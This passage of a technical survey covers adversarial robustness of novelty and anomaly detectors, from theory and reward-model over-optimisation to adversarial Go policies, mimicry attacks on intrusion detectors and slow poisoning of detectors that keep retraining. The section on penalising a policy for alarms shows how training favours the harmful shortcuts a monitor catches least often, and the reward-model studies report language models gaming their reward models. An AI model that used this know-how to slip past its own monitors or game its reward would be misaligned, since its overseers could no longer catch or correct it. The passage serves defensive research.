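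The conversion fails when a question has many good answers. For example, two good summaries of an article may share no sentences. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task on which mitigation works but detection is impossible, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions. Each question has a difficulty level, and a valid answer to a question of level $k$ is itself a question of level at least $k + \lfloor\sqrt{k}\rfloor$. An attacker can therefore feed the model its own answers until it reaches a question it can't answer. Encryption hides the levels of half of all questions, so the attacker can submit the hard question in encrypted form, and no efficient detector can tell it from an ordinary one. A mitigator can still answer it by drawing fresh examples, about 1,000 (up to a constant factor) if the model was trained on a million.

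The result proves that it is possible to withstand an attack without detecting it. The task is artificial, though, so the result isn't evidence that mitigation works better than detection for real language models.

### How the assumptions differ

| Result | Rules considered | Test data available | Computing power | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score detects all novelty | any score | one input | unlimited | any rate, but equal on familiar and novel inputs |
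| Novelty is unlearnable without further assumptions | any detector | none during training | unlimited | needless alarms must become rare |
| Robust detector gives robust classifier | any detector | one input | unlimited search for the classifier | free on altered inputs, an error on unaltered ones |
| Rejectron | finite VC dimension, including the correct rule | whole batch, unlabelled | must find the best rule in the class | free on replaced inputs, limited on honest ones |
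| Abstaining in sequence | finite VC dimension, including the correct rule | one input at a time, labelled afterwards | unlimited | free on replaced inputs, limited on honest ones |
| Detection against mitigation | efficient models and defenders | inputs to judge, plus fresh labelled examples | limited for both sides | rare on honest inputs |

The largest difference is in the goal. In the first two results, a detector must recognise novelty itself, whereas Rejectron only has to avoid wrong answers, so it can accept the points on Zhang's diagonal if its classifier labels them correctly. This goal is easier to meet, but it requires every possible input to have a correct label and the labelling rule to stay the same after training. Those conditions can hold for a filter that sorts images into permitted and forbidden, but they fail in the standard case for a novelty detector, such as when a classifier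 whose only answers are cat and dog is shown an aeroplane.

Restricting the class of rules removes the other impossibility result. The scattered numbers can mislead a learner because any set of numbers might be the familiar one. If the correct rule must be an interval, a few labelled examples determine the correct labels for most of the range. The guarantee then depends on how well that assumption holds. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule in the class has an error rate of $\eta$ in training and testing, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and needless abstentions below the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$. For an error rate of 1%, that limit is roughly 10%.

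Whether a guarantee is usable can also depend on computing power. A later version of Gluch and Goldwasser's paper describes a task where each input contains a plain bit and an encrypted bit, and the correct label is the decrypted value of the encrypted bit. The two bits always match in training, so a classifier can copy the plain bit. An attacker who encrypts a different bit makes that classifier wrong, and no efficient detector can detect the mismatch without the secret key. If the class of rules consists of copying the plain bit and decrypting with each possible 256-bit key, its VC dimension is at most 256, so Rejectron's guarantee applies. But to reject a large batch of these attacks, Rejectron would have to find a rule that matches the plain bit in training and contradicts it on the test inputs, which would require breaking the encryption.

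## Inputs selected by an optimiser without hostile intent

If a detector accepts 0.1% of bad inputs, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 independent bad inputs gets past it, whether they come from an attacker or from a program that designs molecules. With 5,000 bad inputs, the chance is 99.3%. To keep the chance at 1% for 1,000 bad inputs, the detector could accept only about one bad input in 100,000.

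Good candidates are usually rare, so even a detector that rejects nearly all the bad ones can accept more bad candidates than good ones. Suppose a program proposes a million molecules, of which 10 are excellent, and a learned model wrongly rates another 20,000 as excellent. A detector that accepts 95% of the excellent molecules and 0.1% of the wrongly rated ones lets through about 10 excellent molecules and 20 bad ones, so about two thirds of what it accepts is bad.

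### Why guided search beats sampling

Guided search needs far fewer tries than random sampling to find an input that a novelty detector accepts, because it builds on near misses. Suppose a detector counts how many of 20 yes-or-no features match the training data, and accepts a candidate only if all 20 do. A random candidate passes about once in a million tries. A simple evolutionary search starts from a random candidate, flips one random feature at a time and keeps the flip if the count rises. It starts with about 10 features wrong and needs about 59 tries on average to correct them. A gradient is more efficient still, because it gives the useful direction for every feature at once.

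To find a novelty detector's errors, an optimiser needs a score that rewards partial success, but nobody has to aim it at the detector. If it maximises some other score that tends to be wrong about the same inputs as the detector, it will find the detector's errors too.

In an early example, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images that a classifier would assign to a class with high confidence. Their algorithm stored the best image so far for each class, altered one of these images at random, and replaced the stored image for any class in which the altered one scored higher. They had hoped for recognisable pictures, but most of the images looked like static or abstract patterns. On a digit classifier, every run reached 99.99% confidence for every digit within 50 generations. A classifier is usually less confident on random noise than on real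 digits, but selection had removed this gap.

The kind of image the search could produce affected the classifier's confidence more than how long the search ran. Nguyen and colleagues first changed pixels independently, and after 20,000 generations the median confidence of a classifier of 1,000 kinds of object was 21.6%. They then evolved small networks that compute each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeated patterns, and the median reached 88.1% after 5,000 generations.

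Retraining the classifiers with the fooling images as an extra class didn't help on digits, even after 15 rounds. On the object classifier, it cut the median confidence of newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the classifier may mostly have learned the look of this image generator. It also put 45 of 70 images from the same kind of generator into the extra class, although people had bred those images to look like recognisable things. The improvement might not hold if the optimiser searched over other kinds of image.

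Averaging the confidences of three networks with different architectures didn't prevent the search from succeeding either. After 4,000 generations, the average confidence was at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes. An average of 90% requires at least 70% from each network, so all three misclassified the same images.

### Designs that exploit a learned model

In offline design optimisation, engineers have a fixed set of past designs with measured results and can't test new ones during the search. They train a model $\hat f$ to predict a design's value, then use gradient ascent to change the design so that the prediction rises. The search therefore tends to move towards designs whose value the model overestimates.

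Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train the model to be pessimistic about the designs that such a search finds. They minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[(\hat f(x) - y)^2\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\hat f(x')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(x)\big]\Big)$$

The first term fits the measured values $y$. The second lowers the predictions for designs $x'$, which 50 steps of gradient ascent produce from the training designs $x$, and raises the predictions for the training designs themselves. (ACET treats confidence on noise in much the same way.)

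The table gives the true value of the median design among the 128 that each method proposed. The ensemble method uses the lowest of several models' predictions.

| Task | Best design in the data | Plain ascent | Ensemble, lowest prediction | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.185 | 0.519 |
| Dog-like robot | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.746 | 0.885 |
| Hopping controller | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.222 | 0.375 |
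| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.471 | 0.386 |
| DNA binding | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.645 | 0.497 |

On the three robotics tasks, plain ascent produced designs that scored far below those the engineers already had. The ensemble helped a little and the conservative model helped much more. On the other two tasks, the plain model extrapolated well and pessimism reduced the gain. A method that uses a generative model to keep designs realistic beat the conservative model on the ant robot, with a score of 0.618. Trabucco and colleagues emphasise the best of the 128 designs, where their method looks stronger, but finding the best one requires testing all 128. The median is more relevant to a safety gate, which has to judge a design before anyone tests it.

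They also prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$ and under several assumptions, the model doesn't on average overestimate the designs the search finds. The proof covers designs that the search used in training can reach. A different or longer search could go beyond them, although in their experiments performance stayed fairly stable over more steps.

### Reward-model ensembles

Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer. Over-optimisation occurs when the predicted reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. An ensemble of reward models can act as a novelty detector if its members disagree about unfamiliar answers.

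Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, subtracted a multiple of the variance among five reward models from their average:

$$R(x) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_i R_i(x) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big[R_i(x)\big]$$

Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$ and the five models give a bad answer scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7. The average is 3, the variance is 4, and the final reward is 1, so a good answer that gets 2.5 from every model wins. But if all five models give the bad answer a score of 3, there is no penalty and the bad answer wins.

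They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement. When the language model produced up to 12,500 answers and the ensemble picked the best, they saw no over-optimisation with the variance penalty, or with a rule that takes the lowest of the five scores. Under reinforcement learning, which searches harder, the same two rules reduced over-optimisation but didn't end it. They ended it by adding a small penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be 20 times larger, and performance suffered.

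Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*, which used human preference data to compare two types of ensemble. The members of the first type shared their pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments, while each member of the second had its own pretraining run. Separate pretraining made the members more diverse and the ensemble more robust. On one summarisation task, a larger reward model rated the selected summary above the original model's in 90% of cases with separate pretraining, 87.3% with shared pretraining and 85.3% with a single reward model.

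Even so, training the language models exploited errors that all the ensemble's members shared. About 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, compared with roughly 50% of the answers produced after training against the ensemble. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but poorly far from the training data, where the members may all extrapolate in the same way. The ensembles of ReLU classifiers described earlier fail in this way when their members all become certain of one class.

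Later work has tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions with several output layers on one shared network, and others that average the parameters of separately trained models. Sharing most of the network saves computation but probably makes the ensemble's members more likely to make the same errors.

### Opponents who keep to the rules

An opponent in a game wants the other player to lose, but can influence what that player observes only by making legal moves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained such opponents against simulated robots whose behaviour stayed fixed. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86%, although it just lay on the ground in odd positions. When the researchers hid the adversarial blocker's position from the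 runner, the runner won 99% of games, so the blocker had been winning through what the runner observed.

They also fitted a density model to the activations inside the victims' networks during games against one normal opponent, then measured how probable the activations were in other games. The adversaries produced the least probable activations, so a detector based on this model might have flagged them.

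Opponents that moved at random produced activations almost as improbable as the adversary's, though in most of the games they won less than 1% of the time. In a sumo game between humanoids, even some normally trained opponents produced activations as unusual as the random ones did. A threshold low enough to avoid flagging these opponents might well have missed the adversary. Gleave and colleagues rewarded the adversary only for winning. If it had lost reward for causing unusual activations, it might have learned to cause more normal ones, perhaps while winning less often.

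A more striking example comes from Go, where the victim is far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against the program KataGo with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of games against a superhuman setting of KataGo, though it loses to human amateurs. It wins mainly by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture, so its confidence gave almost no warning.

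Wang and colleagues compared a position containing a ring with one that differed by a single stone and had no ring. They found clear differences in a few channels of one layer of the network. However, they knew what to look for, and a general novelty score that combines thousands of activations could easily miss a change in so few of them.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether KataGo could learn to resist these attacks. Its developer had added ring positions to the training data, which stopped the original adversary. A new adversary still won 56% of games with another form of ring, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues then trained a version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, beat it in 81% of games when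 the defender searched fewer positions but still played at a superhuman level. Replacing the network's architecture with a vision transformer didn't remove the weakness. These defences retrain the player rather than add a detector, but a detector trained on known attacks could also miss new variants, even ones that look almost the same to a person.

### Asking for help

An agent can also reduce risk by handing control to a mentor in novel situations. Many such agents ask the mentor for help when some measure of uncertainty is high. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proves that its agent probably won't cause events that have never happened before.

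The agent has a countable set of world models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that follow any sequence of actions. It assigns each model a probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a fixed threshold $\beta$, and chooses the policy with the best worst case across the selected models.

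Suppose an agent earns 0.6 from its usual work and has never pulled a certain lever. It assigns probability 0.97 to a model that predicts a reward of 1 for pulling the lever, and 0.03 to a model that predicts no reward ever again after pulling it. With $\beta = 0.95$, the agent considers only the first model and pulls the lever. With $\beta = 0.98$, it considers both, so the lever's worst case is 0 and the agent keeps to its usual work.

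If the worst case is zero for every policy, the agent asks the mentor to act. It also asks, with some randomness, when the mentor seems likely to do much better. The probability of asking tends to zero over time, and the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

The safety proof uses an imaginary model for each event $E$. Let $\mu$ be the true world, and let $\mu_E$ be identical to it until $E$ happens, after which all rewards are zero. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, both models have made the same predictions, so no observation can count against $\mu_E$ relative to the truth. If $\mu_E$ is among the models the agent considers, any policy that causes $E$ immediately has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor. With $w(\mu_E)$ as the model's initial probability, the bound simplifies to

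$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \geq 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

If $w(\mu_E)$ is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires a $\beta$ of 0.99999. The designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it. However, $\beta$ must be even higher if the event's model has a tiny initial probability, and the guarantee doesn't cover events that the mentor causes.

The theorem assumes that the set of models contains the true world and $\mu_E$ for every event of limited computational complexity. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the calculations are intractable unless the set is very simple.

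A neural novelty score doesn't inherit this guarantee, even if it triggers the same request for help. It measures how unusual an input looks, and a catastrophic action may not look unusual. Feature collapse, for example, can give a new situation the same features as a familiar one. In the theorem, optimisation can't find an exception, because every policy that causes $E$ has the same worst case under $\mu_E$. But an agent that maximises reward subject to a novelty threshold has an incentive to find inputs that the threshold misjudges. A small ensemble of neural networks is closer to the set of world models, but none of its members has to predict disaster, and they can all make the same mistake, as the reward models that all favoured lists did.

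Asking a mentor also doesn't help if the mentor gives a bad answer. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor overseeing an agent may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never choose that sequence.

### Penalising a policy for alarms

Developers might want to train a policy to avoid alarms, since each one interrupts its work. The obvious method is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward for every alarm. Suppose ordinary behaviour earns 6 and never raises an alarm, while a harmful shortcut earns 10 and raises one with probability $q$. The shortcut pays if

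$$10 - \lambda q > 6, \quad \text{or} \quad q < \frac{4}{\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 5, a shortcut worth 10 that the detector catches 99% of the time earns 5.05 on average. Ordinary behaviour earns more, so training favours it. But a variant of the shortcut that the detector catches 20% of the time earns 9, which is more than ordinary behaviour earns. Raising the penalty to 100 makes that variant worse than ordinary behaviour, but a variant caught 2% of the time still does better. A larger penalty therefore leaves fewer shortcuts that training would favour, and they are the ones the detector is worst at catching. If training finds one, the alarms mostly stop, and the developers may conclude that the policy has become safe.

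Removing the penalty doesn't remove the incentive if an alarm still blocks the action. If a blocked shortcut earns nothing, the shortcut is worth taking whenever $10(1-q) > 6$, or $q$ is below 40%. Developers can use the detector only after training, but if they discard every policy that raises alarms and train another, they are still searching for a policy that doesn't raise them, only more slowly.

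This argument about incentives doesn't establish how often training reaches the evasive variant before it settles on ordinary behaviour. The experiments with reward models offer some indirect evidence. The variance penalty of Coste and colleagues resembles an alarm penalty, since the language model receives less reward when the ensemble's scores differ. The penalty made training safer overall, so optimising against a measure of uncertainty doesn't necessarily make that measure useless. But their language model was small, at 1.4 billion parameters, and most runs lasted only 3,000 steps.

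The lists and long summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues found are limited evidence for evasion. They come from an ensemble that averaged its members' scores, with no penalty for disagreement, and language models trained on single members developed the same habits. The examples show that a disagreement penalty would miss some errors, but not that it drives a policy towards them. A more direct test would be to train policies with and without an alarm penalty, have people label the harmful actions of both, and compare how many of those actions the detector catches.

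## Mimicry attacks on intrusion detection

Some intrusion detection systems are novelty detectors whose inputs are records of what a computer does. A mimicry attack on them has no perturbation budget. An intruder who controls a program can change its behaviour as much as they like, as long as it looks normal to the detector and still reaches the harmful goal. (Other intrusion detection systems look for the signatures of known attacks, which attackers can usually avoid by varying the attack slightly.)

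### Short runs of system calls

A program that needs to open a file, send data or start another program must ask the operating system, and each request is a system call. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, proposed learning which short patterns of calls a program makes in normal use. In the best-known version, the detector slides a window of six calls along the record of normal use and stores every run of six it finds. Later, any run that is not in the store counts as a mismatch, and enough mismatches raise an alarm. The detector ignores the details of each call, such as which file the program opens. (The 1996 version stored pairs of calls and the distance between them, while Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, stored whole runs of ten.)

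Normal behaviour was surprisingly regular. Forrest and colleagues sent 112 varied test messages through the mail program sendmail, which made over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six, about 1,500 stored pairs described all of these calls, and the pairs covered only about 0.00005% of the possible patterns.

An attack that overflowed a buffer in sendmail produced mismatches in 1.5% to 4.2% of comparisons, but one that abused an old mail alias produced only 0.3%. A harmless fault, in which two accounts forwarded mail to each other in a loop, produced 1.8%. Any threshold on the mismatch rate low enough to catch the alias attack would therefore also flag the loop.

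The scheme relies on an attack causing some unusual short runs of calls. This is plausible if the attack's designer hasn't thought about the detector.

### Accepted traces and harmful traces

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, analysed what happens when the designer has. Let $A$ be the set of call sequences, or traces, that the detector accepts, and $M$ the set of traces that reach the attacker's goal. Mimicry is possible exactly when

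$$A \cap M \neq \emptyset$$

Suppose a program makes only four calls: open (O), read (R), write (W) and close (C). Its trace is O R C O R C and so on when it spends the day only reading files, and O W C O W C and so on when it spends the day only writing them. An attacker who takes over the program wants to read a secret and then write it somewhere else, so $M$ contains the traces in which a W comes after an R. The direct attack is O R W C. The attacker can also insert a C and an O that have no effect, which gives O R C O W C.

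| Window | Stored runs | O R W C | O R C O W C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | OR, RC, CO, OW, WC | alarm | accepted |
| 3 | ORC, RCO, COR, OWC, WCO, COW | alarm | accepted |
| 4 | ORCO, RCOR, CORC, OWCO, WCOW, COWC | alarm | alarm |

With a window of three, the detector stores R C O and C O W but doesn't record that they came from different days. With a window of four, only R can follow R C O, so no accepted trace contains a write after a read, and $A \cap M$ is empty. The longer window will cause a false alarm on the first day that the program legitimately reads one file and writes another.

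Real attackers can use many different system calls as padding. Wagner and Soto found that almost any call can be made harmless by giving it an invalid argument, which makes it fail. The detectors they knew of recorded the call but not whether it failed.

A computer can check the condition quickly. With a window of six, the last five calls determine which calls the detector will accept next, so $A$ corresponds to a finite network of states. A second network tracks how many of the attack's necessary calls have happened. Wagner and Soto searched the combined network for a complete attack that raises no alarm, which took less than a second in their experiments. If the search finds nothing, the detector is proven to catch every version of the attack in $M$, but not versions or other harmful goals that the analyst left out.

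### A harmful goal without a shell

Wagner and Soto tested pH, a Linux detector based on Forrest's scheme. pH also slows suspicious programs, delaying the next call by $2^m$ time units if $m$ of the last 128 runs were mismatches. They trained it for two days on a file-transfer (FTP) server, which handled hundreds of large downloads in that time.

They then took a published attack on the server that makes 15 system calls and ends by giving the intruder a shell, an interactive command line. pH caught the original attack, and the search found no undetectable version of it, even with unlimited padding, because three of its calls could not appear in any trace that pH accepts. One of these created a directory, which the attack didn't need because an existing directory would do. The other two were needed only for the shell.

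Wagner and Soto then changed the attack's goal from opening a shell to adding a hidden administrator account. This time the search found a trace with no mismatches, so lowering the alarm threshold would not help. Of the trace's roughly 135 system calls, eight carry out the attack and the rest are padding.

The detector stopped the attacker from starting a shell and forced them to decide on every action in advance. This gave little protection, because an intruder with an administrator account can log in later and get a shell normally, so the goal still open to the attacker was about as harmful as the one the detector blocked.

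Wagner and Soto tested only one attack on one server, and they checked the trace against the stored runs but didn't build a working attack from it. Their training data probably favoured the detector, because a server that also handled uploads and user errors would have had more stored runs, and so a larger $A$. On the other hand, they assumed that the attacker knows most of the stored runs. They suggest that an attacker could collect runs from several similar machines and use only those that all the machines share, but they didn't test this.

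### Arguments and the call stack

Padding calls tend to have odd arguments, which a detector can also check. Inoue and Somayaji (2006), in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, report that a detector that models system-call arguments caught Wagner and Soto's attack. An attacker who knows about this check can look for padding with ordinary arguments, such as opening a file that the program often opens, but has fewer calls to choose from.

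Other detectors inspect the call stack, the part of a program's memory that lists where each running function will return when it finishes. Suppose the toy program reads files in one function and writes them in another. The O that precedes a read has a different return address from the O that precedes a write, so even a window of two is enough to catch O R C O W C.

Gao, Reiter and Song (2004), in *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection*, measured how much this helps on four server programs. They searched exhaustively for the shortest undetected trace that adds a hidden administrator account. When the detector checked the stack, the attack on one version of the Apache web server needed at least 28 calls if the detector remembered one earlier call, and was impossible if it remembered two or more. Checking the stack made a test job take about 6% longer.

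It also makes attacks larger, because the injected code has to carry the return addresses it will forge. For one server, these addresses took up a few kilobytes in some configurations, which may be more than the vulnerable part of memory can hold.

The inventors of stack checking had largely dismissed the possibility of forging return addresses, but Gao and colleagues did it on a small test program. Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues (2005), in *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis*, evaded the check another way. Their attack has the program make each call in its proper context, then regains control by changing pointers that the program will later follow. The attacker then only has to find an acceptable order of calls, as before stack checking. Their tool finds suitable instructions automatically, and they used it to exploit three vulnerable programs without detection. *Static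 Analysis on x86 Executables for Preventing Automatic Mimicry Attacks* (Bruschi, Cavallaro and Lanzi, 2007) responds with a defence that uses a map of the program's possible paths.

Inoue and Somayaji, the latter of whom worked on both Forrest's scheme and pH, think this contest led researchers in the wrong direction. A detector that checks more details needs more training and raises more false alarms, and they argue that these problems, not mimicry, kept anomaly detectors out of ordinary use. Some designers avoided false alarms by computing the accepted paths from the program's code, but such a detector accepts everything the program was written to do, including any back door already in the code.

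They also point out that only one of the successful attacks in Forrest and colleagues' tests, the buffer overflow, could reasonably have used mimicry. The others misused the programs' existing features. This is a fair point about those attacks, but nobody had designed them to evade an anomaly detector. If such detectors became common, attackers would have a reason to prefer attacks that allow mimicry.

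### Blending into network traffic

Some network detectors learn how often each byte value occurs in normal traffic and flag packets with unusual frequencies. In *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, Fogla and Lee (2006) study attacks that shape each packet to match these frequencies. Older methods of disguise made copies of an attack differ from one another, which defeats signature matching, but didn't make them look like normal traffic.

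Suppose normal traffic contains only three characters, with 50% e, 30% t and 20% a. An attack message consists of 60 x's, 30 y's and 10 z's. Replacing x with e, y with t and z with a gives 60, 30 and 10 of the normal characters. Adding 6 t's and 14 a's as padding gives 60, 36 and 24, which are exactly the normal proportions. The message is only 20% longer. (In practice it also needs instructions for reversing the replacement, and their characters count too.)

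*Advanced Polymorphic Worms* describes a worm that collects a profile of normal traffic and then imitates it. None of the three anomaly detectors tested caught it reliably. *Polymorphic blending attacks* classifies this technique as a kind of mimicry, and Wagner and Soto's condition applies directly, with packets in place of traces. Counting pairs of neighbouring characters would make $A$ smaller, because the attacker would have to match many more frequencies at once, but the detector would need more training data to estimate them.

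### Provenance graphs

Newer detectors use provenance graphs to analyze how events are connected. A provenance graph has a node for each process, file and network connection, and an edge for each event that links two of them, such as a process writing to a file. If a web browser downloads a file and runs it, and the new process contacts an unknown server, the graph connects all three steps, even if hours pass between them.

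Detectors often fail to recognise an intruder's padding, even though the graph links it back to the break-in. Goyal, Han and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do*. Detectors cut the graph into small pieces to keep the computation manageable. One called Unicorn looks at most three steps from each node, so it can't connect an ordinary-looking action with a malicious origin four steps away.

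Detectors of this type then condense the pieces into a summary of fixed size, which lets the intruder dilute the evidence. If an attack contributes 50 unusual pieces to a graph of 1,000, adding 9,000 ordinary pieces cuts the attack's share from 5% to 0.5%. ProvDetector tries to avoid dilution by examining only the 20 most unusual paths in a graph. But some rare paths occur in the training data often enough for the detector to learn them as normal. An intruder who repeats such a path up to 20 times can push the real attack out of the top 20.

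Goyal and colleagues tested five detectors on more than 100 attack graphs and evaded them every time by adding to the graphs without changing the steps of the attack. However, 100 of the graphs record the same attack, so the sample is not very varied. For Unicorn, the tests added tens of thousands of events to attack graphs that averaged about 28,000. For comparison, the researchers ran a general-purpose attack based on reinforcement learning against the simplest detector. It found no way to evade the detector in seven days, so a test with that attack alone would have made a weak detector look robust.

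Mukherjee, Wiedemeier and colleagues (2023) also evade detectors of this kind in *Evading Provenance-Based ML Detectors with Adversarial System Actions*. More recent detectors judge each node in context rather than the whole graph, which makes random padding less effective. Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban (2026) evade these newer detectors in *A Context is Worth a Thousand Lies*. For each malicious node, they find a similar harmless node that the detector confidently accepts, and give the malicious node the same connections.

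The table shows each detector's recall (the share of malicious nodes it caught), averaged over the parts of two collections of staged attacks, E3 and OpTC. The last column shows the share of harmless OpTC nodes that each detector flagged before the evasion.

| Detector | E3, before | E3, after | OpTC, before | OpTC, after | OpTC false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0% |
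| NodLink | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 4% |
| Threatrace | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 64% |
| Magic | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 44% |

Nasr and colleagues suggest that evasion was harder on OpTC partly because its records contain more information about each node. That may be true, but the two detectors that resisted evasion best there also flagged about half of all harmless nodes, so their resistance has little practical value. NodLink, which had few false alarms, missed almost all malicious activity after the evasion.

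These tests make the strong assumption that the attacker knows the detector and can check whether each change works, although an attacker could train a copy of the detector on public data. *MirGuard* (2025) presents a detector designed to resist manipulation of the graph, and the relevant test for it is an adaptive attack.

### Traces of the break-in

Wagner and Soto assumed that the attacker can take over the program undetected. The takeover itself often involves no system call, so a detector that monitors only system calls can't detect it. But the attacker may first have to send the program malformed requests. During this stage, the program's own code still determines which calls it makes, and the attacker can't easily make them look normal.

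How much this reveals depends on the program. In a published attack on traceroute, a network diagnostic tool, the calls before the takeover cause only about 8% of the mismatches that a six-call detector counts. In an attack on a later version of the FTP server that Wagner and Soto studied, the calls before the takeover cause 73%. Wagner and Soto's search started from the five calls that the server had made just before the takeover, so the transition from normal to malicious behaviour caused no mismatch, but the search did not count mismatches from earlier in the break-in.

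pH's delays could make such mismatches very costly. Suppose a break-in leaves 20 of them close together, and the time unit is a hundredth of a second. Each further call then takes about 2.9 hours. The mismatches only drop out of the 128-call window after more than a hundred such calls, so the intruder has to wait about two weeks. With five mismatches instead of 20, the whole wait is under a minute.

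The objection is therefore strong only when the break-in is noisy, and an intruder who knows of several vulnerabilities can pick the quietest. Even when a break-in is noisy, the operator may not be able to tell whether it succeeded. In Forrest and colleagues' tests, two failed attacks on sendmail produced mismatch rates of 0.4% and 1.7%, which overlap with the rates for successful attacks. If the intruder's steps after a takeover look normal, an operator who sees only the earlier mismatches may reasonably conclude that the attack failed.

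### Using a system's own tools

Forrest and colleagues acknowledged that their scheme would probably miss someone using another person's account, such as an intruder with a stolen password, and suggested profiling each user's habits as a possible remedy. Security specialists call an intruder's use of tools already on a system "living off the land." The Hacker News' *Masters of Imitation* (2026) reports that 81% of attacks involve no malware. That figure doesn't measure how many of these attacks an anomaly detector would miss, since a person can use ordinary tools in very unusual ways.

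In the extreme case, the intruder needs no padding because the harmful trace is already normal. Suppose an administrator looks up 20 customer records a day to answer questions. An intruder who uses the same account to look up 20 records on the administrator's day off may leave the same log as the administrator does on a working day. The two days differ in who used the account and why, so the detector would need other information, such as the administrator's holiday calendar, to tell them apart.

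A detector trained on the administrator's habits would still flag an intruder who copied all 10,000 records at once. Copying them at 20 a day would take 500 days, although the intruder may want only a few of them. A detector that keeps learning may offer less protection, because the intruder can increase the daily number slowly enough for each new level to become normal.

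## Gradual poisoning of detectors that keep learning

Suppose the detector that watches the administrator's account relearns every week and flags any day with over 20% more lookups than the previous week's daily average. An intruder can look up 24 customer records a day in the first week, 28 in the second and 33 in the third, staying just within the limit. Copying all 10,000 records this way takes 102 days instead of 500, and by the end the intruder is looking up 276 records a day.

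Engineers retrain detectors because normal behaviour changes. Kloft and Laskov give the examples of network traffic, which varies with the time of day, and system calls, which depend on the applications a computer runs. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) cites two recordings of the same test plant that differed so much that a detector trained on the older one was useless on the newer one.

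Nobody can check all the new training data by hand, so a common precaution is to learn only from inputs that raised no alarm. This keeps out sudden changes but lets in gradual ones. An attacker needs only the ability to send inputs that the detector accepts, not access to the stored data.

### Dragging the centre

Kloft and Laskov analysed a detector simple enough for exact results. It accepts any input within a fixed radius of $c$, the mean of $n$ training points, and updates $c$ after each acceptance. Distances below are in units of this radius, so the boundary is at distance 1. If a harmful input lies at distance 3 from $c$, the attacker has to move the centre towards it by $D = 2$.

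The best attack point lies on the boundary, in the direction of the harmful input. The detector accepts it and the centre moves a little, so the next attack point can lie slightly further out.

If the detector keeps all its data, the $k$-th attack point is one of $n + k$ points and moves the centre by $1/(n+k)$. After $i$ attack points,

$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{1}{n+k} \leq \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right), \quad \text{so} \quad i \geq n\,(e^D - 1)$$

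The attacker's effort grows exponentially with distance because each new point counts for less, but this also makes the detector adapt more and more slowly to real changes.

A detector with a fixed window of $n$ points must drop one whenever it adds another. In the simplest version, the new point replaces one copy of the current mean. Every attack point then moves the centre by $1/n$, and the attacker needs only $i = nD$ points. The table compares the two for $n = 1{,}000$.

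| Displacement in radii | Attack points, all data kept | Attack points, fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,720 | 1,000 |
| 2 | about 6,390 | 2,000 |
| 5 | about 147,400 | 5,000 |

Kloft and Laskov's update formula implies that dropping the oldest point instead makes the attack easier, although they treat this rule as similar to the previous one. The first attack points each shift the centre further than under the previous rule because they replace old points around the original centre, rather than copies of a mean that has already moved. Moving the centre by two radii takes about 1,160 attack points.

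A detector could also drop the stored point nearest to the new one, to try to keep its data varied. In simulations with 100 stored points, the attack still moved the centre at a steady rate, which rose with the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, the attack was about as slow as against a detector that keeps every point, but in 100 dimensions it was faster than against the detector that drops a copy of the mean.

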